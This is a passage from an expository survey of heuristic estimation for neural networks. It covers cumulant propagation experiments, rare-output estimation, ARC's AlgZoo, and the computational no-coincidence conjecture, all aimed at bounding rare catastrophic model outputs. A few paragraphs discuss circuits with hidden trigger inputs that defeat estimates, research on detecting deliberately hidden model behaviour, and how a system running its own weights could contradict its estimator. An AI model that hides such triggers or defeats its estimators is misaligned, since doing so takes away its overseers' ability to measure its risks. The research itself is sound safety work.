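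No three bits can have these covariances. If $A$ and $C$ each agree with $B$ 95% of the time, they must agree with each other at least 90% of the time. Christiano and colleagues use the same covariances to get a negative estimate for the average of a square. Cumulant propagation has all the properties they ask for except respect for proofs.

Replacing every negative estimate with 0 would discard the information behind it, and a simple version of this fix would break linearity. In the three-bit example, a better default is to assume that $A$ and $C$ are related only through $B$. Their covariance is then $0.9\cdot0.9=0.81$, and the probability becomes 0.0025, the chance of two independent disagreements, each with probability 5%. This is the least committal default that fits the known covariances. Christiano and colleagues don't know how to extend it to higher cumulants without exponentially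 more computing time.

### When somebody finds a new correlation

A theorem about a random oracle remains true whatever anyone discovers about SHA-256. But if someone finds a harmful correlation in SHA-256, the theorem no longer gives a good reason to trust a scheme that uses the hash function, and it doesn't provide a corrected security bound. Cryptographers have to change the hash function, change the scheme, or, as Zhandry did, prove a new theorem in a more realistic model. A heuristic estimator instead takes the correlation as another argument and uses it to produce a new answer.

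Christiano and colleagues make several such revisions in a heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem, which states that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. For $n=4$, they first treat whether a number is a fourth power as independent of whether it is a sum of two fourth powers, and estimate a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Checking one small case lowers this to 2.3%. Multiplying a solution by any positive whole number gives another solution, and accounting for this lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Correcting for the uneven spacing of fourth powers raises it to 1.7%, and correcting for their remainders after division by 5 raises it to 2.2%.

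For $n=3$, the same method predicts infinitely many solutions with probability 1, but only about three with $a$ and $b$ up to a million. A search up to a million finds none, which has a probability of about 5% under this method and so is suspicious but not conclusive. The explanation is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

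Christiano and colleagues regard this reversal as unusual. The method also predicts infinitely many solutions to $a^4+b^4+c^4=d^4$, although Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none. A mathematician found the first solution in 1988, and the smallest has $d=422481$.

Revising an estimate only helps if someone finds the missing correlation in time. The estimate of $10^{-18}$ for a catastrophic output doesn't include the chance that the three conditions are related in a way nobody has noticed. For a rare failure, that chance could easily be the larger part of the risk.

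### Why not use a fixed random model?

Number theorists have a counterpart to the random oracle. In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed replacing the primes with a random set that includes each whole number $x>1$ independently with probability $1/\ln x$. Under this model, a statement is likely to be true of the primes if it is true of almost every such set. Christiano and colleagues find models of this kind insufficient for several reasons.

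Each model covers few questions. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures, but that Cramér's model justifies only about 30%. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, since they judged the arguments themselves.

Mathematicians also decide informally when the model applies. They usually trust it for "global" questions about the primes, but "global" has no precise definition here. Cryptographers have the same difficulty with the random oracle model, because nobody has stated exactly which schemes it covers.

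Even where Cramér's model applies, it needs corrections for facts such as parity, as the simple estimates for pairs of primes did. Christiano and colleagues point out that correcting the model by proving facts about the primes, and then considering only random sets that share those facts, allows arbitrary conclusions. For example, suppose the shared fact is that, up to a million, the set either matches the primes exactly or has fewer pairs differing by two than Cramér's model predicts. This is true of the primes because they match themselves. A random set almost never matches the primes exactly, so nearly every random set that shares this fact has fewer pairs than the model predicts, even though the primes have more.

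Christiano and colleagues would therefore rather derive such models from simpler principles than add them to a list of assumptions. They can partly do this for both examples. They obtain the density $1/\ln x$ by treating divisibility by different primes as independent. Their estimate for SHA-256 likewise builds on the program's individual operations, so anyone who doubts the result can examine the steps one at a time.

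## How accurate has assuming independence been for neural networks?

The evidence for assuming independence in neural networks consists of a few theorems and experiments, many by the researchers who devised the estimation methods, whereas the record for hash functions comes from decades of use in schemes that attackers had good reason to break. But researchers can often check an estimate of a network's average output by running the network billions of times. Estimates that start from independence and correct for the largest correlations have been very accurate for wide, shallow networks with random weights. They become less accurate as networks get deeper, and there are few results of any kind for trained networks.

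### Wide networks with random weights

Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron receives the outputs of all neurons in the previous layer. They drew the weights at random, as at the start of training, and estimated the average output over standard normal inputs. The networks had 4 to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They tracked cumulants up to order $K$, with $K$ from 1 to 4. To find the true averages, they ran the networks on $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) inputs.

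They scaled the errors so that sampling with $N$ inputs has a mean squared error of exactly $1/N$. An estimate with a mean squared error of one in a million is as accurate as an average over a million sampled inputs. They measured compute by counting arithmetic operations, so an estimate can be compared with sampling that uses the same amount.

At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about a thousandth of the error of sampling for the same compute. With four hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times lower than that of sampling. With eight, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. Wu and colleagues also tried quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random choice does, but it reduced the error by at most a factor of 10.

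The error falls like $1/n^K$ for networks of width $n$, as the theory predicts. Even $K=1$, which ignores all correlations between different neurons, gives an error proportional to $1/n$. It takes about as much arithmetic as a few runs of the network, but it is as accurate as running the network on a number of samples proportional to $n$.

This accuracy depends on getting the variances right. Wu and colleagues also tested a simpler version that, for $K=2$, calculates each neuron's variance from only the first term of the series for covariances, and it did much worse than sampling. For a ReLU neuron with a standard normal input, the simpler version gives a variance of 0.25 instead of the correct 0.341. Every neuron in the layer has a similar error, so the errors don't cancel, and making the network wider doesn't help.

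Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm reaches a given small error about $n$ times faster than sampling as the width grows. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but in experiments the method also worked with relu, tanh (an S-shaped function) and GELU (a smoother version of relu). These comparisons count operations, not running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithms often run more slowly than sampling because nobody has seriously optimized them for the hardware.

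### Rare outputs

To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with one that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input is above 3. They gave their method about as much compute as sampling with 5,695 inputs. Sampling with that many inputs would almost always miss an event with a probability far below 1 in 5,695.

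Their method had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that (about 1 in 570,000), and it remained better than sampling and three other methods until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower (around $2\times10^{-8}$). These networks had width 256, with three relu layers and the final threshold layer.

Brute force can still check probabilities of this size, since an event with probability $10^{-8}$ happens about 170 times among 17 billion random inputs. Nobody could run the network enough times to check an estimate of $10^{-18}$, like the one in ARC's example of three independent conditions. The experiment is good evidence that the method can estimate probabilities well below those a sampler with the same compute could detect, but trusting it at $10^{-18}$ would still mean extrapolating by about ten orders of magnitude.

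### Depth and the estimation challenge

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of their method is at most proportional to

$$\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K,$$

where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. Their measurements roughly agree at large depth. For $K=3$, doubling the number of layers would then multiply the error by up to 8, while sampling's error, on the same scale, doesn't grow with depth at all.

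The formula also helps explain why the method does badly in narrow networks. With 8 layers of 256 neurons, $L/n$ is $1/32$, so raising $K$ by one can reduce the error a lot. With 8 layers of 16 neurons, $L/n$ is $1/2$, and the formula's constant factor, which depends on $K$, can easily cancel the gain. Tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimates worse in narrow, deep networks. Nobody knows whether a method that avoids sampling can match sampling for very deep random networks, or for narrow ones when the required error is very small.

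ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd created a public contest about this weakness, the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random relu network and estimates its neurons' average outputs. They may use any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expected the best algorithms not to sample. According to AIcrowd, the score is the mean squared error in the last layer multiplied by the fraction of the compute budget used, and using less than half the budget doesn't improve the score further.

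The warm-up round, which opened in May 2026, used networks with 8 layers of 256 neurons. For the next round, in June and July, the organizers quadrupled the depth to 32 layers (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). If Wu and colleagues' conjecture is right, this would raise the bound on their method's error for $K=3$ by a factor of 64. The computing budget also quadrupled, to $2.72\times10^{11}$ operations per network. That is enough to run the network about 65,000 times, so contestants had to beat the accuracy of averaging that many samples.

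It's hard to tell from what contestants have published whether methods based on independence did best in this round. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey posted on the contest's forum, describes the published methods as a heavily selected sample. It cites a contestant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 with better scores than the contestant's own, nearly all of them undocumented. The census attributes this to the prizes, which gave contestants competing on score a reason to keep their methods secret.

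One published method, *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (2026) by a contestant with the username skibidi toilet, doesn't start from independence. It uses the fact that a relu network without bias terms doubles its output when its input doubles. The length of the input therefore contributes only a known constant, which leaves only the average over directions to estimate. The method estimates this by cubature, which evaluates a function at carefully chosen points and takes a weighted average. This is closer to improved sampling than to the deductive methods ARC hoped for.

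The final round ran from August to 19 September 2026. AIcrowd's timetable scheduled the results for 1 October and a workshop at the NeurIPS conference for December.

### When does a random network behave like a random function?

Wu and colleagues fix a network's weights and average over its inputs. A random oracle's outputs on different inputs are independent, so to compare networks with random oracles, one can instead fix several inputs and ask how the outputs vary over the random choice of weights. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when a wide random network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent.

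They considered networks without bias terms, scaled the weights so that signals neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer, and used inputs of equal length. The correlation between the outputs on two inputs then shrinks exponentially with depth exactly when the activation function $\sigma$ is nonlinear and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)] = 0$$

for a standard normal $z$. Otherwise, a nonlinear activation function makes the correlation approach a positive limit. In both cases the theorem excludes pairs in which one input is a multiple of the other, since these have related outputs in any case.

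To see why the mean matters, take two inputs whose signals are uncorrelated in some layer. The activation function acts on each separately, so the average product of the results is $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]^2$. Dividing by the average square gives the correlation in the next layer,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]}.$$

For relu, the mean is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and the average square is $\tfrac12$, so the correlation rises from 0 to $1/\pi\approx0.32$ in a single layer. For an activation function whose mean is zero, the correlation stays at 0.

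Relu and GELU therefore fail the condition, while tanh and relu with its mean (about 0.399) subtracted from every output meet it. For two inputs with a correlation of 0.5, Dunbar and Aaronson's formula gives the following values in the limit of infinite width.

| Layer | relu | relu minus 0.399 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

With ReLU, the correlation keeps rising towards 1, so a very deep network gives nearly the same output for all inputs of the same length. With the shifted version, the correlation eventually falls by about 27% per layer.

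Real networks have finite width, which adds corrections. Dunbar and Aaronson use an approximation that ignores those of order $1/n^2$. They estimate that, for most activation functions, the width must grow exponentially with the depth to keep the remaining corrections as small as the correlations. The theorem therefore describes networks much wider than they are deep.

Many networks use ReLU or GELU without a shift, which makes them unlike a random oracle even before training. Wu and colleagues still get accurate averages for such networks, because their method works from the actual weights and doesn't need outputs on different inputs to be unrelated. In this respect, ARC's step-by-step use of independence is safer than replacing the whole network with a random function.

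### The gradient independence assumption

Researchers had assumed independence when studying random networks well before ARC. To train a network, a program calculates the gradient, which describes how the error would change with each weight. The program works backwards through the layers, multiplying by the transposes of the weight matrices that produced the output. In the late 2010s, theorists predicted the typical size of these gradients by pretending that the backward pass uses random matrices independent of those in the forward pass. This is called the gradient independence assumption.

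The assumption is false, since the forward and backward passes use the same weights, but its predictions often agreed with experiments. In 2019 Greg Yang proved that, for a broad class of wide random networks, it gives the right answer if the final layer's weights have mean zero, are independent of all other weights, and are not used elsewhere in the network. He also showed that it can give wrong answers when this condition fails, and how to correct them.

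A small calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose the last hidden layer computes $h=Wx$, where $W$ is an $n\times n$ matrix of independent normal entries with variance $1/n$. The network then squares each entry of $h$ and returns half the average. Up to a constant factor, the gradient with respect to $x$ is

$$W^{\mathsf T}Wx.$$

The assumption replaces $W^{\mathsf T}$ in the product $W^{\mathsf T}Wx$ with an independent matrix $\widetilde W^{\mathsf T}$, which gives a vector with no preferred direction and an average squared length of $|x|^2$. The true gradient tends to point along $x$, because each weight is multiplied by itself in $W^{\mathsf T}W$, and its average squared length is about $2|x|^2$. The predicted value is therefore about half the true one, however wide the network is. If the final layer instead gives the squared entries of $Wx$ random weights with mean zero, the positive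 and negative contributions cancel and the prediction is correct.

Researchers can use Yang's condition to determine, before running experiments, which networks they can safely analyze by assuming independence. Cryptographers would like a similar theorem for random oracles. Yang's condition applies to networks with random weights, but training makes the weights depend on one another.

### The spin-glass model

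In 2015, Anna Choromanska and colleagues assumed independence in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* to explain why training works so well. Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower the error, so it could get stuck at a poor local minimum, where every small change increases the error but a much better solution exists elsewhere. Choromanska and colleagues argued that in large networks almost all local minima are nearly as good as the best one.

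"The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks" wrote a ReLU network's output as a sum over all paths from an input to the output, where a path contributes only if every neuron along it is active. Treating the paths as independent of one another and of the data, along with several other simplifications, turned the error into the energy of a spin glass, a disordered magnet that physicists already understood well.

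The paths are far from independent. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has a million paths, but which of them are active depends on only 200 neurons. Choromanska and two co-authors themselves presented reaching such conclusions under weaker assumptions as an open problem.

In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016), Kenji Kawaguchi proved, without assuming independence, that in networks without activation functions every local minimum of the squared error is as good as the best one. For relu networks he dropped most of the earlier assumptions, but he still assumed that whether a path is active is independent of the inputs and weights. In 2018 Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir proved that some small relu networks do have poor local minima. The conclusion therefore can't hold for all relu networks, though this doesn't contradict a prediction about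 typical large ones.

The spin-glass prediction was therefore suggestive, but nobody knew how far to trust it. Experience with training networks couldn't test it well either, because training can succeed even if poor local minima exist.

### Small steps beyond random weights

The direct evidence about trained networks comes from small models, and it is mixed.

Wu and colleagues first went beyond random weights by using their estimates for training. They trained a student network of width 8 to copy a random teacher network of width 16. They estimated the average difference between the two networks from the weights and adjusted the student to reduce it, whereas ordinary training would compare the networks on sampled inputs. The student learned well, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient. They suggest that the estimates became less reliable as the student's weights stopped being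 random.

Training can make a few high-order cumulants much more important, as ARC explains. An estimator would then need advice about which ones to track and a way to update that advice after each step of training.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested an independence assumption on trained language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They tried to estimate how likely a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, was to rank a particular unlikely word or word fragment first when given random text from a specified distribution.

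One method for detecting rare outputs records a model's internal activations just before the final step and splits each set into two parts, one along the direction that most directly favours the rare output and the other containing everything else. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every recorded value of the first with every recorded value of the second. Ten thousand runs give a hundred million combinations, so the method can detect outputs too rare to appear in the runs.

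This was better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, in which a program searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for having favoured them. Importance sampling doesn't require the two parts to be independent, but it works only if the search finds the relevant inputs. For these models, searching for actual failures worked better than extrapolating from typical activations, but the comparison doesn't show which would work better for a failure that is very hard to find.

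ARC has also studied networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final layer is trained and the first layer stays random. It approximated the network by a polynomial in its inputs instead of using cumulant propagation. The estimator receives the polynomial's coefficients as advice, which ARC believes a program could learn during training. The estimator must then sum an infinite series, which brute force can approximate if the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input. For less extreme widths, ARC reported substantial progress but no complete solution in 2025, and it gave no measurements.

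An ARC researcher, speaking only for himself, later wrote that the group did not yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem of finding structure in a network and turning it into advice. He added that if it kept failing to find good simple examples, that would be "a huge red flag".

### AlgZoo

Fully trained networks can be very hard to analyse even when tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and are trained to find the position of the second-largest. ARC aims to calculate a network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as by testing it on random lists.

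The smallest of these that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. Its answer depends on the sign of $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, where the positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, checking which coefficient is larger shows that the answer is always right. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about 1 part in $2^{11}$, so the network's dividing line is very slightly off the correct line, $x_0=x_1$. The two thin wedges between the lines cover a total angle of about $2^{-11}$ radians out of a full turn of $2\pi$, which gives an error rate of

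$$\frac{1}{2\pi\cdot 2^{11}}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Even at this size, checking every region separately would be wasteful, so ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. The resulting estimate was about as accurate as sampling with the same compute. To check that this wasn't luck, ARC added random noise to the weights and averaged the estimate's squared error over many altered networks.

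ARC could no longer match sampling on a network with 432 parameters, which has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One, for example, keeps the largest of zero and every number seen so far except the latest. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to any simple role. Its approximations also introduced errors, which grew as it considered more complicated neurons. ARC used what it had learned to design by hand a network that is right 99% of the time, but this did not produce a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

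AlgZoo is only indirect evidence about the presumption of independence. ARC's successful estimates relied on exact geometry and symmetry in networks small enough for people to inspect, not on treating neurons as independent. Deductive estimates can therefore compete with sampling for some trained networks, but this method does not scale because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

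Sampling is also hard to beat on this task. Ten thousand random lists are enough to measure the 432-parameter network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to estimate that accuracy equally well from the weights with the same compute.

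## Can a computation be built for which such estimates fail?

Canetti and colleagues' signature scheme fails with every efficient hash function, because an attacker can submit the function's own code. Similarly, for any heuristic estimator, a programmer can write a program that runs the estimator on the program's own code and then does whatever makes the estimate wrong. But the program has to run for longer than the estimator, and a single pass through a neural network is too short for that if the estimator examines the whole network. An estimator can also fail on a circuit that doesn't run the estimator, if the circuit's designer has built in a reason for its behaviour and kept that reason secret.

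### A program that contradicts its own estimate

Christiano and colleagues give an argument of this kind against requiring that, for every true logical sentence, further arguments can push an ideal estimator's probability towards 1, whatever arguments it has already received. They consider a sentence $G$ which states that further arguments cannot always do this for $G$ itself. If $G$ is true, the estimator fails the requirement. If $G$ is false, further arguments can always push the estimator towards certainty about a false sentence. They don't find this troubling, because a sufficiently complicated question may remain unsettled however many arguments are given. They know of no similar obstacle to the weaker requirement that an estimator never permanently rules out a true sentence.

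The following version for programs is not in their paper. Let $E$ be an estimator that reads a program's code and returns a guess at the program's average output over random inputs. A programmer can then write a program $D$ that works as follows:

1. It ignores its input and reconstructs its own code, using a standard programming trick.
2. It runs $E$ on that code and obtains an estimate $p$.
3. If $p$ is at least $\tfrac12$, it outputs 0. Otherwise it outputs 1.

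$D$ gives the same output on every input, so its true average is either 0 or 1, and the estimate is wrong by at least $\tfrac12$. For example, if $E$ returns 0.7, the true average is 0. $E$ can't avoid the error by running $D$, because $D$ begins by running $E$, so neither would finish.

A heuristic estimator can recover from this failure because it also accepts arguments. $D$ contradicts only the estimate that $E$ returns without arguments. Somebody with enough time can run $D$, see that it outputs 0, and give $E$ a record of the computation as an argument. If $E$ respects proofs, it corrects its estimate. A programmer could build that argument into a new program that contradicts the corrected estimate, but a record of the new program's computation would correct the estimate again.

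### Why a circuit can't run its own estimator

$D$ has to finish running $E$ before it can output anything, so $D$ needs more time than $E$ takes to analyse $D$. This is easy to arrange for ordinary programs, since a few lines of code can run for years. But a circuit uses each gate once per input, and a feed-forward network likewise performs a fixed number of operations.

Suppose $E$ takes ten steps for each gate of the circuit it analyses, and a circuit needs at least one gate to imitate each step. A circuit with 1,000 gates would need 10,000 gates to imitate $E$'s work on it. If the designer enlarges the circuit to 10,000 gates, $E$ takes 100,000 steps to analyse it, so the circuit is still too small. For the same reason, a network can't imitate any of the estimators tested on random networks, since even the one that needs the least computation takes about as much arithmetic as a few runs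 of the network. ARC's target allows far more computation, because an estimator that has to match a thousand samples may use as much as a thousand runs.

This rules out only one way of making an estimate fail, since a circuit too small to run $E$ may still do the opposite of what $E$ predicts for some other reason. The limit is also less strict for systems that run a network many times. A language model runs its network once for each word or word fragment, so a long answer can involve more computation than an estimate for a single pass requires. A system that could read its own weights and run code could in principle behave like $D$, but only against estimators that need less time than the system has.

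The 2025 attack on GKR similarly required a circuit deep enough to compute the Fiat–Shamir hash function. A large enough circuit can do this because the hash function's input is only a short digest of the circuit, so hashing it takes no more computation as the circuit grows. An estimator, however, has to work through the circuit itself, so it needs more computation for a larger circuit. Estimators that examine every gate therefore already have the protection that Arnon and Yogev's puzzle adds to proof systems.

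Canetti and colleagues got around a time limit by having the attacker supply a short proof of a long computation. A circuit could similarly check a short proof of $E$'s answer instead of running $E$. But the proof would have to be part of the circuit's input, and a random input is almost never a valid proof, so the circuit's average output would hardly change. This method is more likely to make $E$ fail when $E$ must decide whether *any* input makes a circuit output 1. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 exactly when its input is a valid proof that $E$ answers "no" for that circuit. If $E$ answers "no", such a proof exists, so the circuit outputs 1 on it and $E$ is wrong.

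### A circuit with a stored hash value

One special input can make an estimate wrong without any self-reference. For example, a circuit could compute the SHA-256 digest of a 256-bit input and output 1 if the digest equals a stored value. If the stored value is unrelated to the hash function, the calculation for the all-zeros digest applies, so the expected number of matching inputs is one and the chance of at least one is about 63%.

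Now suppose the designer picked an input, hashed it, and stored the result. That input makes the circuit output 1, so the correct probability that some input does so is 100%. The circuit looks no different, because the stored value is 256 random-looking bits in both cases, and nobody knows a feasible way to tell whether it came from hashing an input.

If the designer reveals the input, anyone can correct the estimate by running SHA-256 once. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about Fermat's equation, where finding one solution would raise the estimated probability that a solution exists to 100%. For the circuit, revealing the input also raises the expected number of matching inputs from one to about two, because each of the other inputs still matches with probability $2^{-256}$. Sampling wouldn't help with either version of the circuit, because finding a match would take around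 $2^{256}$ attempts.

The error can be much larger than the difference between 63% and 100%. Suppose the circuit uses SHA-512, which returns 512 bits, but still takes 256-bit inputs. Assuming independence, the chance that any input matches the stored value is at most

$$2^{256}\cdot 2^{-512} = 2^{-256}.$$

If the designer made the stored value from an input, a match is nevertheless certain.

These estimates are reasonable for a stored value picked at random. They fail when somebody used the hash function to make the value, because this introduces a correlation that the presumption of independence leaves out. Anyone who suspects this can adjust the estimate. If there is a 50% chance that the value came from hashing an input, the estimate for the SHA-256 circuit rises from 63% to about 82%. For the SHA-512 circuit, even a one-in-a-million chance of a planted input is far greater than $2^{-256}$,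 so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that somebody planted one.

A network could contain such a circuit too, and behave well unless part of its input hashed to a particular value. In 2024 Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu studied the theoretical limits on detecting behaviour deliberately hidden in a model. Whether ordinary training would ever produce anything similar is a separate question.

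### The no-coincidence principle

No estimator can be expected to find a planted input by itself. ARC instead conjectures that whenever a circuit behaves surprisingly enough, someone could in principle point out a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* takes this idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason.

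Gowers wanted to explain why mathematicians believe statements that nobody has proved. For example, they believe that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of $\pi$. If 11% of the digits were 3s, that would be an outrageous coincidence unless there were a reason for it, and there is no sign of one.

The reason need not be a proof. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1 when divided by 4. Mathematicians can prove this only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved statement about the primes, but they have a heuristic explanation. The primes and their powers together ought to be evenly balanced between the two remainders. The square of an odd prime always leaves 1, so the primes themselves must leave 3 more often.

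Christiano and colleagues believe that mathematicians have found adequate explanations, in this looser sense, for a significant majority of well-studied patterns. They expect that a thorough investigation of a still unexplained pattern would very likely succeed within months or years. This is some evidence for the principle, but it rests on their informal judgement of what counts as an explanation.

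Christiano and colleagues' best candidate for an exception is the consistency of strong axiom systems such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. There are infinitely many possible proofs from these axioms, and if each had some independent chance of ending in a contradiction, one of them almost surely would. So we need a reason to think that ZFC is consistent, and ZFC can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. They sketch two possible heuristic reasons, but think it is too early to judge them without a working estimator.

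### From the principle to a conjecture

ARC wanted a version of the principle precise enough to be true or false. It began with a simpler problem, counting triangles in a random network of points and links. Suppose the network has three groups of 10,000 points, and each possible link between points in different groups is present with probability 1%. The expected number of triangles is a million, with a standard deviation of about 2,000. A network with well over ten million triangles would be an outrageous coincidence.

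Hilton, one of ARC's researchers, reports that the principle is true in this setting. Given the right short piece of advice, a verifier whose running time is proportional to the number of links can always identify the structure behind so many triangles. The time limit is essential because a slower verifier could count the triangles itself. ARC found the result relatively uninteresting and moved on to circuits, which can express many more mathematical questions.

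ARC's first version for circuits was about circuits that output 1 on every input. This version had two problems. A verifier didn't need any advice, because it could try a few random inputs instead. And for some natural ways of generating random circuits, most circuits give the same output on every input, so always outputting 1 is no coincidence. ARC then considered circuits that turn $2n$ bits into $n$ bits and never output all zeros. Trying random inputs no longer helps, because an all-zeros output may be too rare to find, but random circuits of this kind still don't behave like random functions.

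ARC solved this second problem by using reversible circuits. Every gate in a reversible circuit can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. Cryptographers conjecture that nobody can efficiently distinguish a sufficiently deep random reversible circuit from a random permutation (a random rearrangement of all possible strings).

### The conjecture

Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that maps $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits. $C$ has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

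For a random permutation, this would be extraordinarily unlikely. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and the output for each ends in $n$ zeros with probability $2^{-n}$. On average, $2^n$ inputs therefore violate the property. If we treat them as independent, the probability that none does is

$$\left(1-2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n=10$, this is about $10^{-445}$.

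The property is so unlikely that no circuit of moderate size should have it by chance, even though there are a great many such circuits. ARC suggests generating a random circuit from $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, where each gate permutes the eight possible values of three bits. For $n=20$, there are fewer than $10^{70{,}000}$ such circuits. By the formula above, each has the property with probability below $10^{-455{,}000}$, so the expected number with the property is below $10^{-385{,}000}$.

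Hilton explains that ARC chose $P$ for this reason. Ordinary coincidences don't need an explanation. Ten bits can specify any of about a thousand events, and if each happens with probability 1%, about ten will happen by chance.

But circuits with the property exist. The simplest flips every bit of its input. For $n=2$, it turns 110100 into 001011. An input that ends in $n$ zeros always gives an output that ends in $n$ ones, so the circuit has the property for every $n$. For $n=20$, this circuit alone raises the probability from below $10^{-455{,}000}$ to at least $10^{-70{,}000}$. The estimate fails because it treats the circuit as a random permutation, and it is easy to see from the circuit why it is an exception.

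The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that every exception has a reason that somebody could point out briefly. More precisely, there is a verifier $V$ that runs in polynomial time, takes a circuit $C$ and an advice string $\pi$, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit $C$ with the property $P$, some advice $\pi$ whose length is polynomial in the size of $C$ makes $V$ accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes $V$ accept.

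The limit on length prevents the advice from listing the outputs for all $2^{2n}$ relevant inputs. Christiano and colleagues regard such a list as a valid proof but a bad explanation, because it is just as surprising that every entry works out as that the circuit has the property. ARC thinks the conjecture probably holds even if the advice can be only slightly longer than the circuit's description.

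ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove the conjecture from the usual axioms, because it is probably impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. But ARC thinks somebody could realistically find a particular verifier that seems to work.

### Why 99% and not 100%?

If the figure in the conjecture were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists consider false. NP covers the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs, and coNP those whose "no" answers do. For example, if the question is whether a circuit outputs 0 on every input, an input that gives 1 proves that the answer is no, but nobody knows how to give a short proof whenever the answer is yes.

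Deciding whether a reversible circuit has the property $P$ is at least as hard as deciding whether an ordinary circuit ever outputs 1. Given any circuit $B$ with an $n$-bit input and a one-bit output, we can build a reversible circuit that reads three $n$-bit blocks, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and leaves them unchanged if $B(x)=1$ but flips every bit of $z$ if $B(x)=0$. An input ending in $n$ zeros then gives an output ending in $n$ zeros exactly when $B(x)=1$, so the reversible circuit has the property exactly when $B$ never outputs 1. If a verifier never wrongly accepted a circuit, every such $B$ would have a short proof that it never outputs 1, and NP would equal coNP.

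ARC also believes that NP and coNP are different. A verifier that only has to reject 99% of random circuits has a much easier task, because it can accept any circuit that is visibly not random. Hilton suggests it could begin by counting the gates of each type, since their proportions are predictable in nearly all random circuits.

Such a verifier will accept some circuits that lack the property. For example, suppose a circuit leaves the first $n$ bits of its input alone and scrambles the other $2n$ with no visible pattern. Only $2^n$ different scrambled blocks matter, so the chance that the circuit has the property is about

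$$\left(1-2^{-n}\right)^{2^n}\approx\frac1e\approx 37\%.$$

The verifier has to accept the 37% of these circuits that have the property. If it can't distinguish them from the rest, it has to accept the rest too. That is allowed because these circuits, taken together, are a tiny fraction of all reversible circuits.

The stored hash value illustrates this allowance. Let $B$ be the SHA-512 circuit from above, with $n=256$, and let $C$ be the reversible circuit built from it. If the stored value is random, $C$ almost certainly has the property, although probably nobody can prove it. The advice could be that $C$ flips the last 256 bits unless a 512-bit match occurs. If the designer planted an input, $C$ lacks the property, but the same advice still applies. The verifier may accept the circuit in both cases without contradicting the conjecture. So even if the conjecture is true, a verifier's acceptance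 shows only that a circuit has a plausible reason for its surprising behaviour, which may still have hidden exceptions.

The choice of 99% is somewhat arbitrary. The follow-up post *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, under an additional assumption, a slightly weaker version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. Hilton replied that he didn't yet see why the assumption should be true.

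### Reasons that only a secret key reveals

Cryptography suggests an objection to the whole approach. A circuit may behave surprisingly for a reason that nobody can find without a secret key. For example, a designer can use homomorphic encryption to build a circuit that works on encrypted values, so that only someone who can decrypt them can understand its behaviour.

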